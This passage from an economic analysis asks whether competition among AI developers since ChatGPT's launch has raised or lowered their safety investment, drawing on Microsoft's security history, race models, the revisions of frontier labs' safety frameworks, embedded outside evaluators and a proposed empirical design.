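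In July 2026, Microsoft reported that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress (*July 2026 SFI progress report*, Microsoft, 2026). Phishing-resistant logins protected 99.97 per cent of its combinations of users and devices. The company had also removed 1.4 million unused apps and was using AI systems to search its cloud services for weaknesses; its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the findings (*Securing our future*, Microsoft, 2026).

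These figures are more specific than the "steady progress in every area" that Microsoft reported in November 2025. But most of them measure work done rather than attacks prevented, and Microsoft chose and calculated them itself. Even a very high average can leave a serious gap, since the 2023 intrusion succeeded through a single forgotten key.

### From software security to AI safety

Microsoft's history rules out two simple claims about competition and security. A lack of strong rivals does not always lead to neglect, since Microsoft spent heavily on security while it was dominant. High profits are not enough to make a firm invest in security, since Microsoft had them for years before it acted. But one company's history cannot show whether safety work peaks at intermediate competition, because there is no otherwise identical company with more or fewer rivals to compare it with.

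Microsoft's response was easier than the same response would be for an AI developer. Attackers wrote the worms to exploit particular flaws, which engineers could find and fix. An AI system may cause harm through its own behaviour, with no attacker and no single line of code to correct. Microsoft could also send customers a patch within weeks, though the worms of 2003 showed that many would not install it.

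Microsoft's security failures were public and easy to count. Code Red appeared on the evening news, and its victims included paying Windows customers. Some AI failures are equally visible, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But nobody sees a rare disaster that safety work prevents, and the first visible evidence that the work has failed may be the disaster itself. A company that waits for an embarrassing incident before it invests can recover more easily from a worm than from an accident that harms millions of people.

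Time was also cheaper for Microsoft than it would be for a frontier developer, which could lose its lead during a two-month halt.

The signing key is probably a closer parallel to AI safety than the worms are. Customers could not inspect how Microsoft handled its keys, just as they cannot inspect how a developer tests an unreleased model, and competition from several capable rivals did not make up for that. Only an intrusion and a government inquiry with access to the company and its competitors revealed that Microsoft protected its keys less well than they did.

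## Safety investment after the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Other companies had been developing similar models without hurrying to sell them, and the launch suddenly meant they could lose business by waiting. The increase in competition came from outside these companies, much as privatisation came from outside the British industries in the 2005 study. How AI developers then treated safety is therefore a possible test of the theories.

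### What each theory predicts

The theories differ on the amount of safety research and on the safety share:

| Theory | Amount of safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals try to escape competition | Rises, if buyers reward safety | Rises a little |
| Laggards lose heart | Falls | Falls |
| Developers race for a first-mover advantage | Rises if rivalry brings in new money, otherwise falls | Falls |
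| Rivals can use each other's alignment research | Falls | Falls |

The small rise in the share for level rivals comes from the earlier worked example of a safety lead.

Under the inverted U, the rise in competition after ChatGPT's launch should have increased safety research if competition had been weak and reduced it if competition was already strong. Either result would fit the curve, so this one rise in competition can at best show which side of a peak the industry was on.

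*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that can make their AI systems better and safer by working on them longer before release. The first to release gets more than half of the market. Suppose each year of work removes 63 per cent of a system's remaining faults and the interest rate is 10 per cent. By Qi's formulas, a firm without rivals releases after about 29 months. With two firms, the first releases after about 13 months if it gets 55 per cent of the market, and after less than nine if it gets 60 per cent. In this example, even a small first-mover advantage cuts the time for safety work by more than half. Qi adds that each additional firm strengthens the incentive to release early.

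### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. A month later, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

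Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. Users in the United States and Britain could try it from 21 March.

The race models predict this timing. The same company, with a model it already had, moved faster and accepted more risk once a rival released first. But the episode is evidence about release decisions and only weak evidence about research, because a company can rush out a product and hire more safety researchers in the same year.

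Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was a challenger. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's responsible AI principles to products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts that Microsoft had announced in January, when many technology companies were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

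Microsoft's responsible AI workforce grew over the same period, at least by its own generous count, even though a well-known team disappeared. In May 2023 the company reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published a year later, gave more than 400 for the end of 2023. Microsoft did not say how many people worked on AI altogether, so the share working on responsible AI is unknown.

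Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Because this was more than two months before ChatGPT launched, the launch cannot explain the closure, though accounts of the retreat from AI ethics often include it. In November 2023 Meta broke up its separate Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Meta has not described their new work in any detail, so it is unclear whether the move reduced safety work.

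These teams mostly dealt with fairness, privacy and harm to users, and did little work on rarer, larger dangers such as losing control of an AI system. Their closure is weak evidence about alignment research, which Microsoft and Meta hardly did in 2022.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date.

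In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. This is the most specific promise any developer has made about resources for safety research, but it fixed an amount, so OpenAI could keep it even if the share of its computing power that went to safety fell sharply. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power at the time. A fifth of that over four years is 80 unit-years. If the company's total doubled every year, it would have 1,500 unit-years over the period, and the team would get about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing at four times a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, the team would get less than 1 per cent.

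OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its members to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed sources told the press that the team never got its 20 per cent. Leike's statement is first-hand, but he was leaving after a disagreement, and he gave no numbers.

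The dates fit the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. OpenAI made the pledge when no other model matched GPT-4, and disbanded the team two months after Anthropic first topped a public leaderboard. But there is a simpler explanation. In November 2023 Sutskever and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and a conflict that serious could have ended the team even without competition.

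OpenAI continued its alignment research. By 2026 it listed eight areas of technical safety work under two leaders, including methods for reading a model's reasoning and detecting scheming.

### New teams and the first frameworks

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, grew during this period. It released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. It now has separate teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so some of the safety expertise that OpenAI lost stayed within the industry.

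Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023 and presented the merger as a way to move faster. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote that their team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent by August 2024, nearly doubling in about 20 months. Their summary does not include growth figures for the teams building Google's models.

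Developers also published the first safety frameworks in these years. These set out how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one on 19 September 2023, OpenAI on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Anthropic presents the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers as its "race to the top". Rivals did copy the idea, but governments were also pushing for it. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework appeared four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to have one. Anthropic's example may have influenced what the others wrote, but the summits explain the timing at least as well.

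### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies soon added clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included announcing the change publicly and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

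Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went furthest, because it dropped the promise to pause alone, which had been the strictest. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises to delay development only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
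|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no rival is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead ends |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

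The table leaves out the case in which several developers are level and at least one is careless, which is the main concern in the race models and probably the most likely case. The promise for a leader follows the same logic as Armstrong and colleagues' model, because safety depends on the size of the lead and disappears with it. The escape-competition effect would produce the opposite pattern, with the most safety effort when rivals are level.

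Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals also gets weaker as the number of rivals grows, because a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 80 per cent with one rival, 51 per cent with three and 33 per cent with five.

Competition was one of several reasons Anthropic gave for no longer binding itself to safety pauses. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In a longer explanation, the company said its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could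 not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before it ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The revision was a response to expected competition, made before the company had lost any customers by pausing, so it is not evidence of how many a pause would lose.

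The same document also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and grade itself in public against a list of safety goals. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause even where no promise required it to, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. A company can still be careful when it decides for itself whether to pause, but outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't.

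Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic regard the revision of its policy as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. If this distrust spreads, the revision will reduce what any developer can earn from promising to be safe, because buyers will have less reason to believe the promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Seven outside experts assigned the index's grades, but the institute chose the experts and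 the subject to press for more caution.

### The calls for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three set a similar condition, that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop together in a way others could verify, and none offered to stop first.

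On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had alarmed many researchers, and a former Anthropic researcher had just warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

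Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the position of Anthropic and OpenAI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Neither company wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public, which rewards speed.

Critics saw a commercial motive in the executives' calls for a slowdown. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who thinks the executives wanted to turn a short technical lead into a lasting barrier, since they could afford audits and tests that smaller companies could not. David Sacks, a former White House official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The newspaper notes that Amodei's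 essay came a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, that no company had slowed down, and that OpenAI had released a new flagship model earlier that month.

Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, and Amodei's essay also supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, so the newspaper had its own reasons to attack the essay. But its main point does not depend on who makes it. Gan's race model implies that a company interested only in profit would also ask for a coordinated pace.

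Investors do not seem to have expected large profits from a slowdown. AI shares fell in the days after the calls for one, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. This evidence is weak, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, and the companies that sell chips and data centres would lose from a slower pace even if the developers gained. The calls could easily have been both sincere and convenient. We can learn little from them about safety investment, since Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 as making clear that the company would not slow down alone.

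### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out one part of its proposal on its own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

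Unlike a pause, letting in a few evaluators hardly slows a developer down, though it takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy. Two close rivals did it within about a month of each other without waiting for an agreement. Slowing down means losing a place in the race, and each developer has made doing so conditional on the others. Rivalry therefore seems to have weakened promises that might have taken a lot of time, while leaving in place safety measures that take little.

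The evaluators' independence is open to question. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern that some of them have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. As with New York's garages, a developer that can choose among four evaluators may find a lenient one. Publishing evaluations without giving developers a veto offers partial protection, because others can then examine a lenient evaluator's work.

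### Staff, money, publications and testing time

Most of the useful figures on safety investment are not public. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five responded, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

Commentators have guessed at the missing figures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates the number of safety staff and concludes that it is very small compared with the money going into capability. That may be right, but no company document supports her estimate, so it cannot show whether the number has risen or fallen since 2022.

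Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. All research roles together made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. They also report that 21 openings for chip work made up 3 per cent of OpenAI's list, which implies about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research. Safety openings must have been fewer than that, unless OpenAI lists some under engineering or policy. But job advertisements show the staff a company wants to add, not the staff it has, and one listing may lead to several hires or none.

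In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, dated up to 2025, as safety or other work based on their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Readers of the study pointed out that it missed much of Anthropic's alignment work, which the company puts on a separate website. Google DeepMind's figure also includes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots.

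Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, and competition gives them more reason to hide it. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes all the safety work and half of the rest. Safety then makes up 33 per cent of its publications. If tougher competition leads it to publish only a tenth of the rest, safety's share rises to 71 per cent, although the research is the same. We would therefore expect growing secrecy alone to raise the safety share of publications.

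Money for outside researchers has grown. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for alignment research, with help from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Its core areas include health and AI resilience, which covers independent testing and safety research, but it has not fixed how the money will be split between them. The full $1 billion would equal about 3 per cent of the company's costs in 2025. The foundation is also a shareholder giving money to outsiders, so its spending does not show what the company spends on its own safety research.

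Testing time should be the most sensitive measure, since in the race models developers cut it first. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended. Most of that work took place before or just after ChatGPT's launch, so the figure is a useful baseline. Several newspapers later reported that OpenAI had cut its testing drastically. The reported testing times come from unnamed testers and no company document supports them, so they cannot be used to measure a change from that baseline.

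In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety policy to require full tests after every six months of improvements to a model, instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly. The same revision dropped a rule that testers should use 1 per cent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and replaced it with a general duty to match the effort of a likely attacker. The new rules may lead to better tests, but while outsiders can still check the testing interval, they no longer have a figure for computing power to check.

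The timing of testing matters as well as its length. In the 2026 survey, one developer said outside evaluators finished before its staff began using a new model widely, and another said its evaluators finished afterwards. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use begins.

### Leaders and laggards since 2022

The index allows a rough comparison between leading and trailing developers. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth with a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Of the eight developers that the institute had also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade in 2026, one received a higher grade, and three received the same grade.

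This fits the prediction that competition discourages laggards more than leaders. But the top three companies were unusually concerned about large risks from the start, and the Chinese companies work under different rules and publish less. The theory is also about how much developers spend, while the index grades what they disclose and do. The institute added two indicators on harm and military use and a new expert to the panel, so some of the change in grades may come from changes in method.

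Laggards do not always do less safety work. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes several Chinese developers that became more careful in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page safety document with results from outside evaluators. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of a new model, which is a sacrifice for a company trying to catch up. Thorbecke attributes the shift to the debate abroad and to pressure from Chinese officials, who were planning a law on AI. If this explanation is right, regulation contributed more to the shift than competition did.

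### Why the episode is a poor test

The leading developers appear to have done more safety research after ChatGPT launched, though it probably fell as a share of all their work, and promises to slow down appear to have become weaker. None of these changes can be attributed to competition with much confidence.

The biggest difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. ChatGPT affected every developer of similar models at once, so there is no unaffected frontier developer to compare the others with. The 2005 study had industries that privatisation did not affect for comparison.

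Several other things changed at the same time. Models became more dangerous, which gives even a monopolist a reason to do more safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices build biological weapons. Investors also put much more money into the industry, which raises the amount of every kind of research. And governments went from having almost no rules to holding safety summits, passing new state laws in America and, in June 2026, ordering the suspension of one of Anthropic's models days after its release.

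OpenAI chose when to launch ChatGPT, so the ambitions behind the launch may also have shaped how the company later treated safety. The race had begun before the launch in November 2022. GPT-4 had finished training that August, and Meta had already closed one of its teams. A study that treats the period before the launch as calm would attribute to ChatGPT trends that were already under way.

Developers report selectively on their safety work. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists replies from three of seven developers, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic did not reply in 2025 but scored best in 2026, while xAI replied in 2025 but not in 2026, when its grade fell sharply. A missing reply can therefore mean that a company has little to show, or only that it had no time to complete the survey. Developers announce new teams in blog posts and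 usually close them without publicity, so counts of announcements probably overstate growth.

### What an economist would need

The first requirement is consistent quarterly data for each developer, starting before November 2022. The data should cover full-time safety staff and computing power used for safety research, along with the same figures for all research. Work that serves both safety and other research goals would need its own category. For testing, the useful dates are the end of training, the start of outside tests, the start of wide internal use, and the public release.

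The next step would be to find developers that felt the same event differently. A simple version of the equation is

safety research = developer effect + quarter effect + β × (exposure × after the event)

The developer and quarter effects work like the industry and year effects in the British study. Exposure measures how much of a developer's business the launch threatened, and the coefficient β (beta) shows whether exposed developers changed more than the others. If an exposed developer goes from 50 safety researchers to 120 and a sheltered one goes from 50 to 90, the estimated effect of rivalry is 30 researchers, the difference between gains of 70 and 40.

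The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 may be a better test of how competition affects safety investment than the launch of ChatGPT, which affected every developer. American developers did not choose the date of R1's release, and it should have hurt companies that sell access to their models more than Meta, which makes its money from advertising. A study would still need to check that safety investment at the more and less exposed companies had followed parallel trends before the release. It would also need to account for each company's own capabilities, since a more dangerous model calls for more safety work.

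Even this would show only a slope. To find a peak, an economist needs developers, or periods, at low, middling and high levels of competition, plus a squared term in the regression like the one in the British study. That study had 354 observations, and its result was still open to dispute. Five developers over the 16 quarters since ChatGPT would give 80 observations, and far fewer independent ones, because each company's figures for one quarter closely resemble those for the last. Adding smaller developers would increase the number of observations but mix companies that do very different things.

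Qi's model predicts that rivals' releases will cluster together, which can be checked against release dates. These dates are easier to collect than figures on the staff and computing power devoted to safety. Epoch AI already keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with data on revenue, staff and computing power at the main companies, but nobody outside the developers can yet add the safety figures. The evaluators now working inside two of the developers could add them if their agreements let them count safety staff and computing power by one definition and publish the totals.
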